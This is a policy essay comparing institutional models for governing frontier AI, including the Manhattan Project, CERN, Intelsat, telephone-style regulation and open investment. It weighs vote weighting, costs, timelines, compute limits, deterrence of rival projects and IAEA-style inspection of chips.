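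Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two such results. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

The more serious findings are unpublished. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said there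 was no immediate threat to the public and that the newest American standards were unaffected. But they are rushing to replace the older cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

The joint statement does not mention any request to stop. Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codemaking and codebreaking agency, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Any later work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The NSA has since denied that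 it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The public record therefore doesn't settle exactly what the NSA asked for, but the companies' own account is enough to support the main point. While preparing commercial models for release, they came across something a spy agency would want badly. No customer had ordered it, so a count of sales or users wouldn't have shown it.

Other dangers also come from products for ordinary customers. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It said it would still release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months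 to prepare for attacks that use AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The likely victims and many of the likely attackers are civilian.

The companies found these weaknesses early, told the government and gave defenders some time, all under private ownership, so the episode doesn't show that AI is a weapon that belongs in a state project. They also argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. The episode does count against an institution designed only to sell a service, with nobody inside it who can handle secrets or hold back a product. Intelsat was close to that kind of institution, but it didn't need those abilities.

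MacAskill and Hadshar hope technology will make the separation easier. AI might monitor how members use a shared model and detect military work, or it might help defenders before it helps attackers. Such monitoring would catch a general planning an air strike more easily than a mathematician studying a cipher, because the mathematician's questions would look much the same whatever their purpose.

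### How to count use when members vote

If the main use is commercial, it is natural to give more votes to members that use the system more, as Intelsat did. Telephone traffic was a convenient measure because one minute of conversation was much like another. Forethought's report does not specify an equivalent measure for AI. MacAskill's later plan avoids the need for one by fixing most shares in advance, but members might want to revise them as use changed.

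A member's use could be measured by the revenue from its customers, the computing power their requests consume, or the number of tokens the model processes for them. Tokens are units of text, each usually a word or part of one.

Suppose a project has three members: a host country with most of the data centres, a rich ally, and a poorer ally with a very large population. The project sells a large model for $20 per million tokens and a small one for $1, and the large model needs ten times as much compute per token. The price gap is realistic, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.15 for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model.

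| Invented figures for one year | Host country | Rich ally | Populous ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-model tokens | 30 trillion | 15 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Small-model tokens | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 135 trillion |
| Revenue | $610 million | $305 million | $235 million |
| Votes by revenue | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Votes by compute used | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Votes by tokens | 20% | 10% | 70% |

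Under a simple majority rule, the host can decide everything alone if votes follow revenue, and the populous ally can if votes follow tokens. If votes follow compute, any two members can outvote the third. The members behave the same way in all three cases. If "compute" meant the data centres on a member's territory, rather than the computing its customers use, the host might have 80 percent of the votes.

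Tokens are the easiest measure to manipulate. The host could raise its share from 20 percent to 50 percent by ordering 120 trillion tokens of worthless text from the small model for $120 million. The count would also depend on language, because many models need more tokens for a sentence in a language such as Burmese than for the same sentence in English.

Revenue is more expensive to manipulate. The populous ally would have to spend another $680 million to reach half the votes. But revenue depends on the prices the project sets. If the project doubled the price of the small model and usage stayed the same, the host's share would fall from 53 percent to 48 percent, and the host would lose its majority. Any dispute over prices would therefore also affect votes. Basing votes on compute would avoid that problem, but it would reward members for using models wastefully.

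With all three measures, it can be hard to tell which member's use to count. This was rarely a problem with telephone traffic, because a call connects two places. But an AI agent might work for a German manufacturer through an Irish subsidiary, on computers in Virginia, and members would need a rule about whose use that was. Such rules can matter a lot. The old rules about long domestic calls, for example, raised the American share of Intelsat.

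Revenue averaged over several years, with a limit on any one member's share, is probably the least bad basis for weighting votes by use. It would still give very few votes to members that use little AI but could suffer greatly from it. A country with poorly protected hospitals has a strong interest in what the project releases, even if its citizens buy almost nothing. Weighting votes by use is fair for decisions about prices and investment, but much less justified for decisions about danger.

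### What commercial use changes under each model

Unlike the wartime project, a Manhattan Project for AI would have customers and would have to decide what to do with them. Commercial use also weakens the comparison between AI companies and defence contractors, which depend on the US government as their main customer. A company that gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from the military does not depend on the government in this way, so the government would have to rely more on legal orders to direct it.

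Most potential users of a public laboratory on the CERN model would be businesses. This would matter little if the laboratory only studied safety, because it would have nothing to sell. A laboratory that built models would need a commercial purpose, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest keeping the leading companies from raising their prices too far. They want a coalition of middle-sized powers to do this by funding and publishing an open model one or two steps behind the frontier.

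One commenter, who had co-written an earlier plan for a European CERN for AI, had also given up on a publicly funded effort to compete at the frontier, but doubted any strategy based on open models because Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind. Another reader asked why Europe should spend heavily to enter a business that the two economists expect to be unprofitable. The economists would presumably answer that the coalition's spending is insurance and doesn't need to make a profit.

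Their argument is more troubling for the Intelsat model. They think customers can switch between AI models so easily that most of the gains will go to chipmakers and to the firms that use AI. If so, an ally with a small stake in a model developer might receive much less than it expected. A joint project with no competitors could charge more, but the members' own companies would pay the higher prices. The evidence so far is mixed. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI is still losing a lot of money.

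The argument supports the telephone model most, because that model's rules deal almost entirely with customers. This focus also makes the model incomplete, because a duty to treat business customers equally does not address weaknesses that a company finds before it has a product to sell.

Open investment depends most directly on commercial use, because investors will fund AGI only if they expect to make money from it. Bostrom accepts that the host government may restrict sales of products with military uses, even to its own citizens. Such restrictions are already a financial risk. After the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected the government to step in, and that the order could have a "chilling effect" on research. Shareholders may therefore collect less of the best models' value as those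 models become more dangerous.

### Evidence that could change the answer

The most useful evidence would show whether a company can sell a general model while reliably withholding its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's release of Astra is one test. If outsiders tried for a year or more and could not get the restricted abilities out of the public version, an institution could treat most AI as an ordinary product and guard the small part that is dangerous. If they succeeded within weeks, the commercial product would itself be dangerous, and whoever ran the business would need the powers of a security agency or close supervision by one.

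It would also help to know how often governments already intervene. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. If the government does this with most frontier models, the present arrangement is much less commercial than one would judge from its revenue. A published count of these interventions, even without the reasons, would show whether they are exceptions.

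Companies could also report how they divide their compute between paying customers and their own research, a figure that is currently missing. If a developer used its best model mostly to build the next one, its commercial service would be a by-product, and the history of telephones and satellites would be a poor guide to its main activity.

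## Could any model be paid for and set up in time?

Companies and their investors now spend more on AI than governments ever gave any of the historical institutions. A new institution would have to match some of that money or take control of it while it could still influence important decisions.

### The costs side by side

American prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, but the economy has grown much more. A wartime project can look cheap in today's money even though it was a major national effort, so the table also gives each cost as a share of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year.

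The last row covers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their planned capital spending, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The Manhattan Project's peak share comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), and the present value of COMSAT's share sale comes from Forethought's report on Intelsat. The other conversions are rough.

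| | Cost at the time | At today's prices | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total | $2 billion | $35 billion | 0.9% (US) |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $0.9 billion | $17 billion | 0.4% (US) |
| CERN, yearly budget | 1.2 billion Swiss francs | $1.5 billion | Under 0.01% (member states) |
| Large Hadron Collider, machine only | 4.6 billion Swiss francs | $6–7 billion | 0.02%, spread over a decade or more (member states) |
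| COMSAT, 1964 share sale | $200 million | $2 billion | 0.03% (US) |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.4% (US) |

Adjusted for inflation, each of the four companies spends more in two months than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year. But Berg and Ho estimate that the share of the economy the project took that year would be $122 billion today. That share is a better guide to what a government might do again, because it measures how much of the country's output the government was willing to divert.

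Even by that measure, the four companies together are spending six times as much as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, and three times as much as the Apollo programme did in its most expensive year, when it took 0.8 percent of GDP. The comparison somewhat overstates their effort, since part of the money goes on warehouses, ordinary cloud services and sites abroad, and it is split among four rivals rather than spent on one project. But their spending is still rising quickly. It was $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and Fitzgerald puts the third quarter of 2026 alone at over $210 billion, which is equivalent to spending CERN's yearly budget every sixteen hours.

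A public laboratory would therefore start far behind. The Centre for Future Generations asked for €30–35 billion over three years. Per year, that is about eight times CERN's budget but less than 2 percent of what the four companies spend.

A joint project on the Intelsat model could split the cost among its owners. Suppose MacAskill's project spent at the Apollo level, $244 billion a year, and its owners paid in proportion to their shares. Countries in good standing would get their 10 percent free, so the other owners would cover the whole cost. The United States would pay about $141 billion a year, the other eight founders $41 billion between them, and outside buyers $62 billion. Sales would recover some of this money, but until they did, the American contribution alone would be a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project was at its peak.

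Nationalisation with full compensation would be by far the most expensive option. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, and OpenAI nearly $1.4 trillion. Buying both would cost more than 9 percent of a year's American GDP, about ten times the share spent on the whole Manhattan Project. Hiring the companies as contractors would avoid this expense, which may be the best practical argument for the looser version of the Manhattan Project model.

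The telephone and open investment models need very little public money because investors already supply the capital, but they depend on those investors staying patient. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that shareholders are watching closely for returns. CERN's members, by contrast, have paid their dues for seventy years without expecting a financial return.

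### What Epoch AI thought a government could build

Berg and Ho made their estimate in July 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. They imagined the US government starting a project that pools the private sector's compute and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed ample political support and considered only the limits set by chips and electricity.

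The first of two compute estimates assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. It also assumes that chips deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. The project then trains one model for 100 days, with the chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations.

The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers. On that trend, the project would have as much computing power by the end of 2027 as 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its standard unit. In 100 days those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 500 times the largest training run known at the time and two years ahead of the existing trend.

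The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was manageable because American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority.

The spending estimate quickly became outdated. Three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion, which the four companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. The government would no longer provide money that the industry lacked.

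But no company has put close to 7.4 gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest in November, at about 1.04 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has 0.95 gigawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene has 0.82, so the three largest together have 2.8. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The five largest sites now planned would together have about 9.1 gigawatts by 2028, but several competing companies would be using them.

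A government could still help by consolidating compute. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling American compute would give one project four or five times as much as the largest single project had, and would bring progress forward by about a year even without new money. The chips exist or soon will, since companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Only about a quarter of the world's capacity was in the data centres that Epoch AI tracks, so a government would have to deal with many smaller sites as well as the famous ones.

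Berg and Ho also give reasons to doubt their own figure. A war over Taiwan might lead a government to start such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Very large training runs also need smaller trial runs first, which more money cannot easily speed up.

### Europe's computing time in days of Meta's

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is much smaller. It is due to get 100 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously.

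At the end of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus data centre held the record, with computing power equivalent to 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. If EFAI's chips were all H100s:

- EFAI would have 11,400 ÷ 760,000, or 1.5 percent, of the computing power at that one site.
- Prometheus could supply EFAI's yearly allowance in 100 million ÷ 760,000 = 132 hours, or five and a half days.
- It could supply all five years of the allowance in about four weeks.

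With newer chips, each worth two and a half H100s, a year's allowance would take Prometheus two weeks.

The gap will probably widen, because EFAI's allowance is fixed and the record has been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI projects a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, less than a year after EFAI is due to open. EFAI's 11,400 H100s would be 0.3 percent of that.

If EFAI spent a whole year's allowance of hours on one model, at the 40 percent efficiency that Berg and Ho assume, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly a third of what xAI used for Grok 3, a leading model of early 2025, and few universities could attempt anything close to it. The hours would still be useful for research on new methods, which needs many small experiments more than one enormous run. But they would be far too few to test whether a new method still works at the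 size of the leading models.

### How long each institution took

| | First proposal | Legal founding | First working result | Proposal to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1939, Einstein's letter | August 1942, Army command | July 1945, bomb test | 6 years |
| CERN | December 1949, Louis de Broglie's call for a European laboratory | July 1953, Convention signed | August 1957, first accelerator | Almost 8 years |
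| Intelsat | Autumn 1960, report for Lyndon Johnson | August 1964, interim agreements | April 1965, Early Bird | 4½ years |
| EU gigafactories | February 2025, von der Leyen's speech | Early 2027, winning bids | Mid-2028, if on schedule | About 3½ years |

The telephone model doesn't fit in the table because AT&T was already serving customers when regulators arrived. The rules came slowly. The Communications Act passed 21 years after AT&T's 1913 promise to connect other companies, and the FCC took another 34 years to end the ban on outside equipment. An AI law could take as long to perfect, but people would have AI services in the meantime.

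The gigafactories are the best recent evidence of how fast governments move together. They needed no new treaty because EuroHPC already existed to help run the scheme, but the formal call for bids still came 17 months after von der Leyen's announcement, on July 30, 2026. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 countries had signed a joint procurement agreement by then. Bidding closed on November 12, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives a target opening date of mid-2028.

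The scale has also become less certain. The first announcement was for about 100,000 chips at each of four sites, according to Datacenter Forum. In July, the Associated Press reported that seven sites were planned, each with at least that many. But E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives 25,000 to 75,000 chips for four of the sites and 40,000 to 100,000 for the other three. The funding is also incomplete, since the EU is relying on its €10 billion to attract a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors.

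Companies build much faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so governments that want to catch up have to match a capacity that keeps growing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…* that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030. If world capacity only doubled by then, Europe would need six times what it has today.

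### Measured against forecasts of AI

If a government proposed a new institution in January 2027 and it moved as fast as the one it was modeled on, an Intelsat for AI would produce its first result in mid-2031, a Manhattan Project at the end of 2032 and a CERN in autumn 2034.

Whether that is soon enough depends on which forecast is right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. On that forecast, all three institutions would be set up too late. The deadline might be earlier than 2030, because the first AI that can do research as well as the best people could speed up all later progress.

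The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Even an institution like CERN would be ready five years before then. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. By his forecast, a newly proposed institution would therefore have about a one in five chance of coming too late, even if it were set up as quickly as Intelsat was.

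Forecasts can also change faster than institutions do. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, and rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. It would be unwise to design an institution that is useful only if one of these dates is correct.

### Ways to save time

Advocates of the slower models have several replies, and one of the good ones is that interim agreements have helped in the past. Intelsat's members worked together for more than four years before they began to negotiate permanent terms, and those terms took another four years to come into force, but the satellites were in service throughout. Eleven countries set up a provisional council for CERN in February 1952, and builders broke ground near Geneva in May 1954, four months before the CERN Convention took effect.

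An interim agreement on AI would have less room for mistakes than Intelsat's did. Intelsat's members could renegotiate votes and fees later because the early satellites wore out and members had to buy new ones. If an interim AI agreement gave each member a copy of a powerful model's weights, there would be no reliable way to take the copies back under a later treaty. Negotiators could postpone dividing the profits, but they would have to settle security and access at the start.

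Governments could also shorten the work that follows an agreement by hiring existing companies. Early Bird reached orbit only eight months after the first Intelsat agreements because COMSAT had already ordered it from Hughes. An AI project that hired Anthropic or OpenAI would begin with working models, trained staff and data centres, but governments would then spend time bargaining over the price, the companies' existing customers and their contracts for compute. Hiring companies would help the Intelsat model, which relies on contractors, much more than a new public laboratory with its own staff. EFAI can plan to open within months of its launch partly because it will use existing public computers, but those computers also limit what it can do.

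Aschenbrenner relies on a crisis to speed things up, and *Situational Awareness* predicted that officials in Washington would become frightened "somewhere around 26/27". The Manhattan Project partly supports this, since it went from full commitment to a tested bomb in three and a half years. But the government took 28 months to get from Einstein's letter to that commitment, even though Europe was at war for most of that time.

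A crisis would probably also favour whatever one government can do alone. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act more than 100 times, according to Berg and Ho. Governments and charities also created COVAX, a joint scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world, within months. But rich countries bought doses for themselves first, and by the end of 2021 COVAX had delivered less than half of the 2 billion it had planned. Supporters of a CERN or an Intelsat for AI who are counting on a crisis would therefore need a draft agreement, and partners who had promised to sign it, before the crisis began.

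Slower progress in AI would make the long timelines acceptable again. Delays in building data centres could slow it. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because data centre capacity was delivered late, Fitzgerald reports, though that is a small delay in a total still growing fast. Investors could also lose patience, or a government could limit the pace of development by law. But slower progress would also remove much of the urgency. Governments that no longer expected AGI soon might see little reason to spend $100 billion a year on it, so an advocate can't count on governments having both a pressing reason to act and plenty of time.

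## Could any model keep rivals from building their own?

Even if a new institution were ready in time, a competitor could be close behind it. Aschenbrenner, Brundage and MacAskill all want a lead long enough for developers to stop and test a dangerous model. If a project leads by five months and pauses for three while its nearest rival keeps working at the same pace, its lead shrinks to two months. A second three-month pause would put the rival ahead.

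Whether a model can keep rivals from building their own AI matters most for the Manhattan Project and Intelsat models and for the single-company version of open investment, because their advocates justify concentrating power partly by arguing that it would allow more caution. Neither telephone-style regulation nor a public laboratory that only does research needs a monopoly.

Bostrom concedes that none of the models he compares, including his own, would by itself prevent rival projects, and he thinks governments could add much the same measures against rivals to any of them. A government could require a licence to train frontier models within its borders and grant only one. Congress did something similar with nuclear technology in 1946. But an American licensing law would not apply to a laboratory in Beijing.

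### How long earlier leads lasted

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. The Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens, had both passed that design to Soviet intelligence. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two, so better security would have lengthened the American lead but not made it permanent.

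Groves had also tried to deny rivals the raw material. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy uranium, and by the end of the war it controlled most of the high-grade ore then known. The Soviet Union mined poorer ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia instead. The American monopoly ended sooner than American officials expected. Shortly before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for one was 1953.

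Intelsat faced stronger competition from its own members than from its best-known rival, Intersputnik. The Soviet Union and eight other socialist countries founded Intersputnik in 1971, but it remained tiny compared with Intelsat, according to Forethought's report. The 1964 agreements had ruled out regional systems, but Indonesia, an Intelsat member, launched its Palapa satellites in 1976 and soon rented capacity to its neighbours. Arab states founded Arabsat the same year, and European members founded Eutelsat in 1977. Some members of a joint AI project would probably build rival systems too, since they would learn how to build the technology and want a system they controlled.

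CERN never tried to be the only laboratory of its kind. Socialist countries opened their own at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956, and American laboratories competed with CERN for discoveries. Physicists benefited because one laboratory could check another's results. When Fermilab, near Chicago, found the top quark in 1995, CERN lost some prestige, but the discovery put nobody in danger.

### Chinese models and foreign chip factories

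Today's American lead is much shorter than four years. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Chinese company Moonshot surprised the industry in July with its Kimi K3 model.

American companies also use these models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The companies like the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

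That advice might reduce dependence on China, but it would also add competitors. Open weights are a particular problem for anyone who wants a monopoly, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A company that adapts a downloaded model also needs far less compute than the original developer did, so a limit on large training runs would not affect that company.

Hardware is much easier to restrict. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML sells. Uranium was never this concentrated, because many countries have low-grade ore. But the advantage may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine, though it had not yet made working chips.

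People also evade restrictions, and governments change their minds about them. In 2025 American prosecutors charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a better chip than the rules had allowed.

### Rewards for countries that abstain

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, would ban frontier training outside the project and control the supply of chips. Members would ask suppliers to sell advanced chips only to countries in good standing, or perhaps only to the project. He thinks ASML and TSMC would not have to lose money, because the project's orders would greatly increase total demand. Countries that complied would get the free shares, models and trade that his draft treaty promises, plus a "fair share of newly-valuable resources".

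In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first AGI project could become so powerful that it in effect governed the world. A country that feared this might steal the model's weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Giving countries outside the project a large share of the benefits, and credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, would make these measures less attractive.

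This is a good offer for most countries, since they could not train a frontier model anyway. It is much worse for China, which would have to give up an industry that is only months behind in return for restricted access to models that others controlled. The members would also decide who was in good standing by a two-thirds vote, and China might not have a vote. The promise about sovereignty would come from the only group strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Hadshar say that the reassurance must be credible but do not explain how to make it so.

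The plan is also vulnerable because the founders would depend on a company in Taiwan, which would not be a founder, to enforce their main sanction. MacAskill and Hadshar note that a multilateral project could include the entire chip supply chain, making it harder for outsiders to put pressure on it, but the founders alone would not cover the whole chain.

Even a complete embargo would work slowly. It would stop China from adding foreign chips, but China would keep the ones it already had, and its own chip factories would have a guaranteed market. An embargo might be enough to widen a lead over China in a few years, but it would do little in an emergency that lasted a few months.

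### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a harsher way to restrain rivals. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

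Sabotage could begin with spies who tamper with a training run. It could escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already make these threats, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend. They want governments to make the standoff more stable, for example by explaining in advance what would provoke each response and by building data centres away from cities.

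This would stop anyone from getting far ahead, so it conflicts with every plan that depends on a long lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use it as an argument against a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that China could see such a project by satellite and would have strong reason to attack it. A joint project without China would face a similar risk, although an attacker would have to fight several countries at once.

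Past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them but sometimes backfired. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced fairly quickly. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger weapons programme and hid it better.

AI development would also be harder to deter than a nuclear attack. Governments know when a missile has hit them, but they would have to guess how close a foreign laboratory was to superintelligence. If they overestimated its progress, they would start a war for nothing, and if they underestimated it, they would act too late. They would also have to strike before the training run ended, because afterwards the owner could copy the weights to other sites. The threat of a strike may still discourage an open bid for dominance, but it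 seems far too dangerous as a way to enforce a lasting limit unless governments have better information about what their rivals are doing.

### Calls for an IAEA for AI

Inspectors could provide that information. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman suggested a similar organisation for AI at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also called for some equivalent of the IAEA.

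By July the heads of the three leading companies had each published a plan, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared:

| | Model | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | The IAEA | An American-led forum certifies countries and companies, and withholds models and markets from those that break the rules |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator | An industry-funded body reviews models before release, at first voluntarily |
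| Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | An American agency can block a release from the start |

Only Altman's plan is mainly about other countries. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Access to American customers is one possible reason, but it would not persuade a Chinese company that gives its models away or sells mostly at home.

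Altman's forum would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This resembles the bargain behind the IAEA, which helps countries with nuclear medicine and power while checking that they do not build bombs. It also resembles MacAskill's rewards, except that OpenAI and its competitors would own the technology, not the forum. Those companies would gain from any rule that newcomers found expensive to meet.

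### What the IAEA can do

Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors compare the records with what they find, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. They try to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, soon enough for other governments to react. Many countries have also accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit sites the government has not declared.

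The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot enter a country that refuses it or punish one that cheats. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Before 1991, Iraq worked on a bomb in uninspected buildings at a site that inspectors regularly visited. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

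The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemptions would matter even more for AI. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons, so the IAEA mainly checks that other countries do not acquire them. An AI agency with the same exemptions would inspect countries that have no frontier models but not the United States and China, which are racing to build them.

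The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow offer a better precedent for that problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, but the two sides had together destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by then.

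### Can inspectors count computing power?

The usual objection is that uranium is a physical substance and AI is software. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives and can be sent electronically, while plutonium has to be physically transported. The same chips can also train a new model or serve customers, and an inspector could not tell by looking at them which they were doing.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is sceptical. In July he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to cover what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He would prefer to get minimum guarantees from the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom. This is a strong objection to governing all of AI through one agency, but a weaker one to a single rule about very large training runs.

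Advocates of inspection reply that the agency should count chips. The number of chips a cheating developer would have to hide to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations depends on how long the training run lasts. The figures below assume Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and the power figures cover only the chips.

| Length of secret run | Chips for 10²⁷ operations | Chips for 10²⁶ operations |
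|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 290,000 (200 megawatts) | 29,000 (20 megawatts) |
| One year | 79,000 (55 megawatts) | 7,900 (5.5 megawatts) |
| Two years | 40,000 (28 megawatts) | 4,000 (2.8 megawatts) |

A 200-megawatt site is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies, but a 20-megawatt site looks like many ordinary data centres. The right-hand column matters because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. The project could lower its limit in response, but each reduction would make cheating easier to hide. A developer who wanted to cheat could also spread the training run over a longer period, although a model that took two years to train would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

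The agency would also need a nearly complete list of the world's chips. The 290,000 H100s in the table make up only 1.4 percent of the computing power companies had sold by the end of 2025, and most of the computing power sold is outside the data centres Epoch AI tracks. The agency could register new chips fairly easily at a few factories, but finding those already sold would take years and a lot of cooperation.

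Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of all of them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how training produced those weights. Suppose a country registers 3 million chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them. If inspectors examine 230 at random, the chance that they miss every secretly used chip is 0.99²³⁰, or just under 10 percent. The method only works for chips on the register, and only if nobody can disable the recording.

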